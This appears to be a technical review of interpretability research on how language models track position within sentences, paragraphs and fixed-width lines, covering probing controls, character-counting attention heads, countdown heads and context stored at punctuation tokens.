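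The table doesn't fully support this, because the two scores in each cell are almost the same. The segment index rises with the token index, so a probe can predict it quite well without any information about sentences. If half of the documents had 16 equally long sentences and half had 24, a linear probe given only the token index would score 0.86 on the segment index. With 18 and 22 sentences, it would score 0.96. The encoder with added vectors scored 0.94 after its first layer, which its token index alone could explain. The paper reports no control for this. The RoPE encoder's low scores may therefore mainly show that it lacks an absolute index. The clusters in the position stream are better evidence of sentence structure, but the paper shows them only in plots and doesn't measure how well they match the true sentences.

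The results also say nothing about paragraphs separately, since a newline and a full stop both raise the segment index by one.

For progress within the segment, the differences between encoders are much smaller:

| Encoder | Layer 0 | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoPE | 0.29 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| Distance bias | 0.50 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.50 |
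| Added vectors | 0.20 | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.66 | 0.46 |
| Separate stream, whole vector | 0.43 | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.73 | – |
| Its position part | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.06 | – |
| Its semantic part | 0.42 | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.58 |

All four encoders carry this information, and the fourth carries it in its semantic stream. The position stream's low score is expected because its vectors lie near a smooth curve, and a linear probe can't turn that curve into a value that restarts at every sentence.

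An encoder could score 0.73 without counting tokens. In a 20-token sentence, a signal that marked only the first and last tokens would score 0.27, close to RoPE's result at layer 0. A signal with three levels, for the first four tokens, the middle twelve and the last four, would score 0.77. These encoders also read in both directions, so they can use the end of the sentence as well as its beginning. A next-token model has only the text up to the current word, so it can't tell what fraction of the sentence is over.

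### Why position fades in the last layer

In the encoder with added vectors, the score for absolute position falls from 0.82 to 0.24 between the last two layers (the paper's text gives the second figure as 0.34). Lequeu and colleagues suspected that the training task causes this drop, since the last layer's output is used to predict a word and the word's position is of little further use. To test this, they trained another encoder with a separate position stream, but let the final prediction use all 768 numbers. Its probe scores matched those of the original separate-stream encoder up to layer 4, but its position stream lost much of its information in the last layer, while the original's did not. The two encoders differed only in what the prediction used, so this is good evidence that the masked-word objective causes at least part of the loss.

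Next-token models could lose information for a similar reason. In *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer*, Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2019) trained the same architecture on both tasks and estimated how much each layer's vectors revealed about the input token and about the token to be predicted. In both models, deeper layers held less information about the input and more about the output. Haviv and colleagues found the same late loss of the token index in decoders with 1.3 billion parameters. Position within a sentence might last longer in a decoder because it helps predict whether a full stop comes next, but no one appears to have probed decoders for it.

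Progress within the segment lasts longer in the six-layer encoders. It still scores between 0.46 and 0.58 at the final layer, while absolute position and segment index score 0.24 or below.

The objective can't easily explain every decline. BERT-Base starts to lose word position at its fourth layer, eight layers before it makes a prediction. Lin and colleagues suggest that grammatical structure replaces linear order, since a sentence's main auxiliary verb became easier to identify from the same layers, even when another auxiliary came first. In Gemma 2 2B, sentence and paragraph latents become rare after layer 10 of 26, also long before the output.

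Lequeu and colleagues propose that keeping position in a separate stream improves the representation of language in general. Their encoder had the best or tied-best score on 42 of 65 linguistic tests. The largest gain was on judging sentence order, where it scored 0.89, compared with 0.65 and 0.63 for two RoPE encoders, one of which was widened to match its size. The comparison with RoPE is more reliable than the others because the paper lists identical scores for the distance-bias and added-vector encoders on all 65 tests. Separately trained models are unlikely to match so exactly, so one column may be a copying error.

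### Why Gemma 2 seems to disagree

Gemma 2 also uses RoPE, yet Sun and colleagues found directions in it that track sentences and paragraphs. The results probably seem to conflict mainly because the two studies measured different things. The Gemma directions track the distance since the last full stop or newline, whereas the segment index gives a segment's place in the order. The closest match to the Gemma measure is progress within the segment, on which the RoPE encoder scored up to 0.73. The segment index and progress scores come from the same encoder, which directly supports this explanation.

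The studies also use different standards. The cut-off for the Gemma latents was a rank correlation of 0.4. RoPE's best R² for the segment index was 0.30, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.55 between prediction and target. That result counts as weak in its own study but would have passed the Gemma cut-off, though a probe combines hundreds of numbers and a latent uses only one direction.

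Another candidate is the difference between encoders and decoders. The causal mask gives decoders a rough absolute index, which encoders lack. *Latent Positional Information is in the Self-Attention Variance of Transformer Language Models* points out that every token in an encoder averages over the whole input, so the variance of the attention output is the same at every position. The training tasks also differ. An encoder's input usually includes the end of the sentence, so a running distance is less useful for its task. Lequeu and colleagues chose encoders to exclude the effect of the causal mask, and no one has repeated their comparison with decoders.

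Model size is also untested as an explanation. Gemma 2 2B is much deeper and took far more compute to train, and six layers may be too few for a model to count sentences. The choice of layer is a less likely explanation. Lequeu and colleagues probed every layer, and the best layer in their RoPE encoder for all three targets was the third of six, at roughly the same relative depth as the sentence and paragraph latents in Gemma.

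An experiment in *Shifting Mechanisms* suggests that RoPE decoders can represent an ordinal index, at least for lists. It used models with 665 million parameters and prompts that assigned 20 objects to 20 boxes. A linear probe on the layer 15 activation at each box name identified the box's place in the list with 94.8% accuracy, compared with 5% for guessing. Accuracy was 82.7% in a model that used RoPE only in layers that attend to the last 128 tokens and had no positional encoding in the others. However, the items were not sentences, and an item's place in the list also rises with its token index. The paper's control, a probe for the object paired with each box, shows that other information remained readable but doesn't rule out the use of the token index.

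### What a successful probe proves

A probe for sentence position can score well without finding a position signal, because capital letters and opening words reveal many sentence starts, and full stops reveal the ends. Lequeu and colleagues used encoders whose tokenizer removes capitals, but the other clues remained.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a check on how much a probe relies on memorised words. They gave each word a random label, the same at every occurrence, and trained an identical probe to predict these labels. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this control task. For parts of speech in ELMo, an older language model, the results were:

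| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The second probe gains almost nothing on the real task but is much better at memorising. Selectivity can also reverse a comparison between layers. A linear probe scored slightly lower on ELMo's second layer than on its first (96.6% against 97.2%), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). The first layer may score higher only because it makes individual words easier to recognise. The same could be true of layer-by-layer scores for sentence position. To check, one could train the probe on a random sentence position assigned to each word.

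*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability, still presents selectivity as the way to check a probe, but this measure relies on the assumption that success on random labels is due to the probe alone. The activations can also contribute, because they contain the word's identity, which determines its random label. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption after its own probe scored 74.48% on random labels and so appeared to be the least selective, while the paper's other tests indicated the opposite.

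For numerical targets, *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) shuffled the target values across examples, retrained the probe ten times and reported

1 − (error on real targets) / (error on shuffled targets)

To expose the problem with the segment index, a shuffle has to keep the link between segment and token index, which a full shuffle breaks. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used a suitable control for a different question, whether a state from a model's written reasoning could help the model answer directly. States from early in the reasoning helped more often, so a probe could do well by detecting only how early a state was. The paper therefore shuffled the real labels only among states at the same position. All 50 of its main probes did better on the real labels than on the shuffled ones.

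A control for sentence position would randomly shuffle the sentence numbers of tokens at the same index in different documents. Token 300, for instance, might be in sentence 10 of one document and sentence 15 of another. In the example with 16 and 24 sentences per document, a probe could still reach 0.86 on the shuffled numbers. Only the part of the real score above 0.86 would be evidence that the activations reflect the document's own sentence boundaries.

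Even a probe that passes these controls doesn't show that the model uses the information the probe finds. *Shifting Mechanisms* tested whether models use list position by copying activations between prompts that listed the boxes in different orders. If the model looked up an answer by its place in the list, the copied activation would make it name the box at the corresponding place in the other prompt. In the RoPE model where the probe reached 94.8%, this happened in 17.6% of cases, while the answer followed the object in 56.6%. A similar model with a limited attention window in half its layers had a lower probe score (91.6%) but followed list position slightly more often (19.4%).

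## How can a model count from a boundary and act on the count?

Latents and probes show that a model's activations contain distances from boundaries, but not how the model computes those distances or uses them. Researchers have traced the whole path from boundary to prediction in one case, line breaks in text with a fixed line width. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) does this for Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model whose weights are not public.

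Line length was one of the first quantities that researchers found inside a language model. Karpathy, Johnson and Li (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, reported single cells that tracked line lengths, quotes and brackets. Their networks read one character at a time, so a cell could track line length by changing slightly with each character. The task is harder for a transformer because its tokens vary in length, but even small transformers learn it. Gurnee and colleagues note that *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (2023) grouped the predictions of the 70-million-parameter Pythia model by the weight changes that training on each prediction would produce. Line breaks in fixed-width text formed one of the top 400 groups.

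### What the model has to work out

Emails, court rulings and source code often have a maximum line width, and each line ends at the last word that fits. To predict a line break, a model needs the number of characters in the line so far, the width limit and the length of the next word. The input gives none of these as a number.

Gurnee and colleagues' main example is a passage whose lines are limited to 50 characters. Its last line so far is "element with atomic number 13, also called", and the next word should be "aluminum". The line has 42 characters, which leaves 8. The word takes up 10, counting the space before it and the full stop after it, so the line should break first. Haiku gave the newline a probability of 0.79. In an archival version of the paper, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) pair this prompt with one about element 50, where the answer, "tin", takes up only 5 characters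 and fits on the line.

The model is never told the limit and can only narrow it down from earlier lines. The previous line has 47 characters, and "element" would have brought it to 55, so the limit is somewhere from 47 to 54. To test the model on many widths, the researchers removed the newlines from ordinary prose and rewrapped it at widths from 15 to 150 characters, in steps of five. At each width, Haiku predicted the breaks with high probability by the third line.

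### From tokens to characters

Attention does most of the counting. Gurnee and colleagues report that in Haiku's first layers, the attention heads affect the character count four times as much as the feed-forward parts do.

They explain the principle with a simplified counter that has only one head. The head puts a weight of α on every token since the last newline and the rest of its attention on the newline itself. From the newline it copies nothing. From every other token it copies a vector along a fixed direction u, with a length proportional to the token's character count c. After j tokens the output is

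α (c₁ + c₂ + … + c_j) u

Suppose the tokenizer splits the last line of the example into eight tokens with 7, 5, 7, 7, 3, 1, 5 and 7 characters. If α is 0.05, the newline keeps a weight of 0.6 and the output has a length of 0.05 × 42, or 2.1. The newline takes up the unused attention, so the weights on the other tokens don't shrink as the line grows. The output therefore rises steadily with the count, whereas the 1/t signal for absolute position flattens. The counter stops working after 1/α tokens, here 20, when no attention is left for the newline.

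Haiku's heads are cruder and work as a group. Each attends only to the newline for the first few tokens of a line, then spreads its attention over recent tokens. The newline is an attention sink for these heads, like the first token of a context, but each line has its own. Tokens average roughly four characters, so if a head attends to the newline for s tokens and can spread over r more, its estimate of the character count is about 4s while it attends to the newline and about 4(s + r) once it stops.

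Head 1 in layer 0, for example, attends to the newline for about four tokens and afterwards to the last four to eight tokens. While it attends to the newline, its output favours character counts of 5 to 20 and disfavours counts of 30 to 80. Once it stops attending to the newline, the line must have about eight tokens, so its default estimate is 40 characters. The head adjusts this estimate for token length, shifting it towards 10 to 35 if the tokens it attends to average fewer than four characters, and above 40 if they average five or more. At "called", eight tokens into the line, the estimate would be slightly above 40 because the tokens average 5.25 characters.

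The correction is possible because the token vectors already contain information about each token's length. Gurnee and colleagues averaged the vectors of all tokens with the same number of characters, and the averages for 1 to 14 characters formed a roughly circular pattern.

Other heads stop attending to the newline earlier or later, so together they cover the whole line. The five main heads in layer 0 predict the count with an R² of 0.93, and eleven heads from the first two layers predict it with an R² of 0.97. The heads in layer 1 do a similar calculation but can also use the estimate from layer 0.

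### Why the count lies on a curve

A linear probe on the residual stream after layer 1 predicts the count with an R² of 0.985, which corresponds to a typical error of about five characters for counts spread evenly from 1 to 150. Gurnee and colleagues also trained probes to identify the exact count, and these had a root mean squared error of 5. An error of that size matters when 8 characters remain and the next word needs 10, but the representation becomes more precise over the next layers.

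The score also doesn't show that the model stores the count along a single direction. Suppose that the count n lies on a helix, a curve shaped like a spiral staircase:

h(n) = (cos ωn, sin ωn, n/T)

A linear probe can read n perfectly from the third number alone, so its score would be the same without the other two.

To look for such extra dimensions, the researchers averaged the layer 2 activations at each count from 1 to 150, then used principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of points varies most. Six directions account for 95% of the variance among the 150 averages. The averages form a twisted curve in these six directions, and the curve looks like a helix in the first three.

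The researchers had first noticed the count in individual features of a crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that covers several layers at once. Its dictionary has 10 million features, and ten of them respond to the character count, each over its own range. Two are active at "called", where the count is 42, one for counts of about 35 to 55 and the other for about 45 to 65 (the ranges are approximate, so the second can be active slightly below 45). Usually two or three neighbouring features are active together, and their relative strengths give a position between their peaks. The researchers could closely reconstruct the curve from these ten features alone. The ranges get wider at higher counts, so the count is less precise in long lines. Dictionaries of three sizes produced very similar ranges, which suggests that the division doesn't just depend on how many features the dictionary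 has.

A curve has an advantage over a single direction because the model has to compare the count with the line width. An attention head compares a query and a key by multiplying them. If the count i and the width k were single numbers, the head could compute little more than their product. At count 45, the product is 2,250 for a 50-character line and 4,500 for a 100-character line. The product at the end of the 50-character line is only 2,500, so a threshold low enough to detect that end would also be passed less than halfway through the 100-character line.

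If the count and the width are points on a circle, the head can rotate one of them before the comparison. The score is then

cos(ω(k − i − ε))

which is highest when the line is ε characters short of its width, whatever that width is. RoPE uses the same algebra, but there the angles depend on token indices, while here they depend on the count and the width that the model has computed.

The table gives the scores in a 50-character line for ε = 5. One circle makes a full turn every 200 characters. The last row averages the scores of this circle and a second one, which makes a full turn every 40 characters.

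| Characters so far | 5 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 45 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single numbers, i × k | 250 | 1,000 | 1,500 | 2,000 | 2,250 | 2,500 |
| One circle | 0.31 | 0.71 | 0.89 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Two circles | 0.65 | 0.00 | 0.09 | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.85 |

One circle puts the peak in the right place but hardly distinguishes 40 characters from 50. Adding a second circle sharpens the peak but also causes a smaller rise near the start of the line. Gurnee and colleagues found the same side effect in Haiku, where the similarity between two counts falls as they move apart, becomes negative and then rises again. They call this ringing. It is unavoidable when many values share a few dimensions, and the softmax reduces its effect on attention. Haiku's curve is close to a sum of waves of this kind, which explain at most 10% less of its variance than the best possible set of the same number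 of directions.

A curve also makes neighbouring counts easier to distinguish. On a straight line with even steps, the vector for 150 would be far longer than the vector for 1. The model rescales vectors before each layer uses them, so most of the large counts would end up pointing in nearly the same direction. Vectors on a curve can have similar lengths and still be far enough apart to distinguish.

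This also explains why the count needs several heads. A head's output is a weighted sum of its inputs, so a single head can't add much curvature. In layer 0, each head's output lies almost on a straight line, but the sum of these outputs is strongly curved.

### How boundary heads compare the count with the width

Haiku gets the line width from earlier newlines. At a newline token, it has a separate set of features for the number of characters since the previous newline. Later tokens can read this number through attention.

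Gurnee and colleagues use the term "boundary heads" for the attention heads that compare the current count with the width. In such a head, the query represents the count and the key represents the width. In the residual stream, the directions for counts and widths have a cosine similarity of at most about 0.25. After the boundary head's query and key matrices transform them, the similarity reaches almost 1 for pairs in which the count is slightly below the width. A random head in the same layer showed almost no pattern. The boundary head therefore attends strongly to the newline when the line is nearly full, whatever the width.

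One head can't tell how many characters remain, since it responds in much the same way to 5 remaining characters as to 17. Haiku has several boundary heads with different offsets, and their outputs change most in different ranges:

| Boundary head | Characters remaining at which its output changes most |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 10, and 15 to 20 |
| 1 | 10 to 20 |
| 2 | 5 to 15 |

The outputs sum to a curve with evenly spaced values. Two dimensions are enough to capture 92% of its variance, probably because the model has to distinguish far fewer values than for the full count. The study covers distances of fewer than 40 characters from the limit.

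At each newline, Haiku represents the width of the line that just ended, but lines in the same text differ by several characters. The researchers did not find out how Haiku combines these widths into a single estimate. It might use the longest line so far or an average that favours recent lines.

### How the model decides whether the next word fits

The features for an approaching boundary appear about a third of the way through the model. They don't depend on the next word, so the same ones are active whether it is "aluminum" or "tin".

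Later features combine the remaining space with the length of the expected word. One group of these features is active only if the word would cross the limit, and raises the probability of a newline. Another group is active if the word would just fit, and lowers that probability. In the aluminum example, the most influential feature belongs to the first group, and its two largest inputs are a feature for the word "aluminum" and a boundary feature.

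About 90% of the way through the model, the characters remaining and the length of the next word lie along nearly perpendicular directions. If r is the remaining space and w the length of the word, the model should break the line when

r − w < 0

In the example, the difference is 8 − 10 = −2 for "aluminum" and 8 − 5 = 3 for "tin". Because the directions for r and w are perpendicular, a single plane can separate positive differences from negative ones. Gurnee and colleagues fitted such a plane to average activations and used it to predict where newlines occur in real data. Its AUC was 0.91, meaning it ranked a random position before a newline above a random other position 91% of the time. Some of the errors occur because Haiku doesn't always predict the right word.

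The account of this last step is the least complete. Many words consist of several tokens, and the researchers did not work out how the model handles their total length. Haiku also does not seem to consider every possible next word. An ideal model would give the newline the combined probability of all words that are too long to fit. When the researchers removed the newlines from a prompt and compared the predictions, the difference did not match this rule.

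### What happens when researchers change the count

To test whether Haiku uses the curve, Gurnee and colleagues removed the subspace containing it from the activations of one early layer. The loss rose sharply on newlines and very little on other tokens. As a control, they removed a random subspace with the same number of dimensions.

A second experiment replaced the count with a false one. If a is an activation and μ_n is the average activation at count n, the new activation for a false count c is

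a − μ₄₂ + μ_c

The researchers made this change at "called" in three neighbouring early layers, and gave the token before it a count six lower. If the account is right, the newline should become less likely once the false count is 40 or below, because "aluminum." then fits. Changing the count did alter the prediction, even when they changed only the six dimensions of the curve. They got similar results by removing or replacing the number of characters remaining. The replacements used only the aluminum prompt, so it is less certain how precisely the model follows a false count in other texts.

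The mechanism also predicts a way to mislead the model. Some of the heads that attend from one newline to the previous one also attend to "@@", which marks the start of a section in files that list changes to code. In such a file, it makes sense to start the count there. When Gurnee and colleagues put "@@" into the aluminum prompt without changing the length of the line, the heads also attended to it and the model failed to predict the newline.

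To test whether any odd pair of characters would have this effect, the researchers tried 180 of them. Most moderately reduced the probability of a newline but left it as the top prediction. The few that badly disrupted the prediction were mostly code symbols such as ">>" and "||". Pairs that drew more attention away from the previous newline also tended to change the prediction more. This is a correlation, but it supports the claim that the model counts from the previous newline.

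### The same count in open models

Researchers have since found similar curves in models with public weights. *chasing the counting manifold in open llms* wrapped 1,000 web documents at 150 characters, measured how often each model predicted the newline in the right place, and trained linear probes for the count on a selection of models. Where only a range is available for the newline score, the table gives the range for the whole model family:

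| Model | Newlines predicted | Best layer for the probe | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 12–20% (family) | 6 | 0.36 |
| Pythia-160M | 36% | 3 | 0.74 |
| Pythia-410M | 64% | 6 | 0.72 |
| Qwen3-8B | 63% | 5 | 0.85 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 78% | 11 | 0.87 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 64–75% (family) | 18 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | – | 5 | 0.79 |

Model size doesn't explain the differences, since GPT-2 XL is much larger than Pythia-410M but predicted 19.7% of the newlines. Training data is a more likely explanation, because a model can learn the task only from text with fixed line widths. The two measures also disagree in places, as Pythia-160M has a slightly better probe score than Pythia-410M but predicts far fewer newlines.

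In all of these models except GPT-2, three dimensions account for at least 94% of the variance among the average activations. In the stronger models, the curve makes one turn in about 155 characters, close to the line length of 150. This match is weak evidence that the models use that period, because principal component analysis tends to turn any smoothly changing quantity into waves whose length matches the range studied.

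SAE latents in Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B also respond to different parts of the line. One in Llama is most active about 62 characters after the newline, and one in Gemma about 69 characters after it.

The best causal evidence from an open model comes from Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*. They found the helix at layer 5 of Llama 3.1 8B and removed the three dimensions that contain it. The model's line breaks then missed the limit by much more, while removing three random dimensions had little or no effect.

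Todd and colleagues also asked whether a neater helix would make the model better at the task. They trained small sets of additional weights in two ways, either on the correct newlines or only on making the layer 5 activations match an ideal helix. The table shows how well a helix fits the activations and how far the average predicted break is from the limit, on widths up to 300 characters:

| Llama 3.1 8B | Fit to an ideal helix (R²) | Average error in characters |
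|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.69 | 13.5 |
| Trained on newlines | 0.73 | 4.6 |
| Trained only on the helix | 0.93 | 7.3 |

Training on the helix cut the error by almost half without using the correct newlines as a target. But the better helix can't be the main reason for the drop. When Todd and colleagues copied the improved helix from either trained model into the original, the error fell only from 13.5 to 12.9. The model with the smallest error also has a helix hardly better than the original's. Both kinds of training must have improved something else, perhaps how later layers use the count or estimate the width.

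The count appears at different layers in different models. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) found the curve in layers 18 to 22 of Gemma 3 4B, far later than in Haiku, although interventions on its subspace had more effect in layers 0 to 5. Of the eight transcoder features that clearly peaked at some position in the line, seven each matched a single feed-forward neuron. Feed-forward neurons may therefore play a larger part in Gemma than in Haiku, where attention does most of the counting. *Boundary Detection for High-Dimensional Point Clouds* (Hickok, Al Dalahmah and colleagues, 2026) reproduced the structure at layer 4 of Pythia-2.8B and Llama 3.1 8B. It describes the structure as a surface because the activations vary with the line width as well as the count.

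### What could carry over to sentences and paragraphs

A model could count from a full stop or a paragraph break in the same way as from a newline. A head would attend to the boundary token for the first few tokens after it, then spread its attention over the tokens since the boundary. If the model only needs the number of tokens, this would be simpler than counting characters because it could ignore token lengths. Sun and colleagues didn't trace where the sentence and paragraph latents in Gemma 2 2B get their values, so it isn't known whether the heads behind those latents work like this.

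A boundary head needs a target width to compare with the count, but ordinary sentences and paragraphs have no set length. When a sentence or paragraph does have one, a model can use the same method. Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026), in *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*, asked Llama 3.1 70B Instruct for sentences with a given number of words and a given last word, such as a 10-word sentence that ends in "telescope". The length was almost always right for targets below 11 words, and the median error was still under four words at a target of 24.

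To find where the model stores the target length, the researchers copied activations from a prompt for a shorter sentence into a prompt for a longer one, at the token "-word", which follows the number. From about layer 4 to layer 18, the copied activation made the model more likely to produce the final word at the shorter length. After layer 18 it had almost no effect, so later tokens must have received the target length by then.

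Three heads in layer 18, which Dunefsky and colleagues call countdown heads, read from this token. One has its largest output fairly early in the sentence, another in the middle and the third just before the end, and their combined output grows as the target approaches. The experiment with copied activations shows that the model uses the stored target. The evidence for the heads' role is weaker, because the researchers identified them by the size of their outputs and report no test with the heads switched off.

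The same heads are active when the model has to infer the length. Dunefsky and colleagues gave it two random strings of equal length and had it predict where a third should end. When they replaced the activations at the closing marks of the first two strings with those from shorter strings, the model predicted that the third would end close to the shorter length. The queries and keys in the countdown heads lie on matching curves, with ringing, as in Haiku. In two of the three heads, the queries and keys match best where the current position equals the target. In the third, the match is somewhat skewed.

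The researchers also searched a large collection of text for places where the heads' output resembled their output near the end of a requested sentence. They found such places near the ends of tweets, DNA sequences, table cells and lines of haiku, all of which have a fixed length or a known limit. They picked the examples by hand, so the search shows that the heads respond to many kinds of text, but not how often they do so in ordinary prose.

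A model can also estimate how much text remains when there is no fixed limit. *How Much is Left?* (2026) trained linear probes to predict how many tokens remain in a model's own answer. The estimate rises sharply when the model writes a word such as "Wait" and starts revising its answer. Pushing the activations along the probe's direction changes the answer's length. However, a whole answer is much longer than a sentence, and the model determines the length of its answer but not the length of the next paragraph in an article someone else wrote.

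For ordinary sentences, a model may not need a curve at all. The longer a sentence has run, the more likely a full stop might become, but no sharp limit exists. If the distance from the last full stop is a single number n, a fixed weight can turn it into a change in the score for a full stop:

change in score = b × n

The model doesn't have to compare n with a second number, which would be the main reason to represent n along a curve. A representation without a curve would fit the latents in Gemma 2 2B that rise or fall with distance along one direction. But the test that found them could detect only signals with an overall trend, so a curve might also be present. One could check by averaging the activations at each distance from a full stop and counting the dimensions that the averages occupy, as Gurnee and colleagues did for lines. No one appears to have published this analysis.

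Attempts to find count curves for other kinds of structure have had mixed results. Bassi and Tomar (2026), in *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, examined bracket depth, code indentation, table position and number size in Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3-4B. The average activations for table columns are nearly one-dimensional, those for indentation need two or three dimensions, and those for number size form no orderly curve. Bracket depth also looks one-dimensional, but in Gemma 2 2B the averages for depths 2 to 10 are nearly identical and only depth 0 stands apart, which is closer to a start marker than to a count. The SAE latents that several tasks share are also active mostly when the value is zero, and Bassi and Tomar describe them as features for the beginning of a structure.

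An ordinal index such as "the third paragraph" would need a counter that doesn't restart at every newline. Table rows are the nearest parallel. Gurnee and colleagues found features in Haiku for particular row numbers, and the directions for successive rows form a curve with ringing, as the directions for character counts do. Bassi and Tomar's probes identified the row correctly for 75% to 82% of tokens in tables of up to 15 rows. But table rows are much more regular than paragraphs and contain separator marks that a model can count.

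## What information do models store at sentence and paragraph breaks?

A full stop has almost no meaning of its own, but its residual stream vector is as large as any other token's. At the full stop after "The ferry left at noon", attention heads can gather information from the whole sentence, so later tokens can attend to that one position instead of to five words. A paragraph break could also hold information about the next paragraph, since the model starts writing it from there.

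Storing content at a break is different from using the break to mark a position. The heads that count characters in Claude 3.5 Haiku use the last newline as an anchor, and this would work even if every newline had the same vector. To carry content, the vector has to vary with the surrounding text. Experiments differ in which of the two they disturb:

| Change made at a full stop | Mark | Content |
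|---|---|---|
| Swap its activation with that of a full stop in another text | Kept | Replaced |
| Replace its activation with the average for full stops | Kept | Removed |
| Set its activation to zero | Removed | Removed |
| Delete it from the text | Removed | Removed |

Only the first two changes can show that a model reads content from the full stop.

### Summaries at commas and full stops

The first detailed evidence of such content came from Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*. They gave Pythia-2.8B short stories in which one character loves parties and another hates them. Each story ends with an invitation to a gala and a phrase such as "John feels very", and they measured the difference between the model's scores for "excited" and "nervous". They then copied in activations from a story with the opposite preferences,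 while holding the attention patterns fixed so that the model couldn't simply attend to other tokens:

| Activations copied | Change in the score difference |
|---|---|
| The whole phrase, including its comma | −75% |
| Only the words before the comma | −38% |
| Only the commas | −37% |

The commas carried about as much of the information as the words that expressed the preference. Full stops mattered more when the question was further away. Changing them had 0.29 times the effect of changing the phrases before them when the question followed closely, and 1.15 times the effect when 22 irrelevant tokens came after each phrase.

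Tigges and colleagues also tested real film reviews that contained a comma and that the model classified correctly. Removing the sentiment direction from every token lowered accuracy from 100% to 62% (chance is 50%), and removing it only at commas lowered accuracy to 82%. Replacing each comma's whole activation with the average for commas lowered accuracy by 19 points. The average still marks a comma, so this drop is good evidence that the commas carried content. Such summaries also occur away from punctuation, as in GPT-2 small, which stored the summary of a review at the word "movie".

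In *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models*, Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) found that models differ greatly in how much they rely on punctuation tokens. They fine-tuned GPT-2 small, a DeepSeek model with 1.3 billion parameters and a Gemma model with 2 billion to answer questions about short lists of facts and rules. In each layer, they set the activations at full stops and question marks to zero, or set all the others to zero. In five of GPT-2's 12 layers, the punctuation tokens were both necessary for good answers and enough to produce them. The same was true of one of DeepSeek's 24 layers and none of Gemma's.

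Most of the GPT-2 result comes from the question mark, which was enough on its own in the last five layers. Its importance is unsurprising because it ends the prompt, where a next-token model produces its answer. Full stops were necessary in the first five layers, but zeroing them removes the punctuation itself as well as any content stored there.

To test whether the full stop stores a sentence's content, they replaced the activation at the full stop after "Dave is nice" with the one after "Ben is purple", then asked the model whether Ben was purple. In DeepSeek, swapping at layer 4 made the model answer from the new fact about 60% of the time, compared with about 20% at other layers. The effect also peaked at layer 4 in GPT-2 but was negligible in Gemma. In GPT-2 and DeepSeek, swapping the sentence's words lost much of its effect at about the same depth, which suggests that the information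 had moved from the words to the full stop. All three models had been fine-tuned on this kind of task, so ordinary versions may store less at the full stop.

### What happens without punctuation?

Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Microscope*, measured how much of the preceding text they could reconstruct from a single token. They combined the token's activations from all layers into one vector e_i and trained a copy of the model to write out the earlier text from it. The score for token i is

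C_i = −log P(w₁, …, w_{i−1} | e_i)

so a low score means that the text is easy to recover. In the OPT, Phi and Llama models they tested, punctuation and determiners such as "the" had the lowest scores, while nouns had some of the highest. Determiners don't end anything, so this ability to hold context isn't specific to boundaries. Tokens with little meaning of their own may simply have more room for it.

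They also deleted punctuation or common function words from test questions. MMLU consists of multiple-choice exam questions, and BABILong-4k hides relevant facts in up to 4,000 tokens of unrelated text. The table gives accuracy in per cent:

| Model | MMLU: original | No punctuation | No function words | BABILong: original | No punctuation | No function words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 39.8 | 39.1 | 34.7 | 42.0 | 37.7 | 33.4 |
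| Mistral 7B | 42.3 | 41.1 | 35.9 | 37.3 | 32.2 | 32.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 43.0 | 41.9 | 36.5 | 38.8 | 35.9 | 33.1 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 36.2 | 34.8 | 33.2 | 36.6 | 33.3 | 32.6 |

Removing punctuation lowered accuracy by about one point on MMLU and three to five on BABILong. Accuracy still fell by 1.6 to 6.1 points when GPT-4o deleted only tokens it classified as unnecessary for the meaning. Razzhigaev and colleagues interpret this as evidence that models store context in minor tokens. But deleting a comma also removes a clue to the grammar and makes the text unlike most training data, so accuracy could fall even if the model stored no information at punctuation tokens.

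### Keeping only the separators

A better test leaves the text intact and limits which earlier tokens the model can attend to. Chen, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *SepLLM*, allowed each token to attend to the first three tokens of the context, the most recent 256 and all separators in between. Their separators were punctuation marks, spaces, tabs and newlines. They tested Llama 3 8B Instruct without further training on MMLU and on GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems. The second column gives the share of stored keys and values that the model kept on GSM8K:

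| Earlier tokens available | Share kept | GSM8K | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 77.3% | 65.7% |
| First 3, last 256 and all separators | 47% | 77.2% | 64.7% |
| First 3 and last 380 | 48% | 71.4% | 63.4% |
| First 3, last 256 and every fourth token | 49% | 72.3% | 62.9% |

Separators were more useful than an equal number of recent tokens or tokens at fixed intervals. Reducing the kinds of separator from nine to four barely changed the GSM8K score, but reducing them to two lowered it to about 70% and saved little extra memory.

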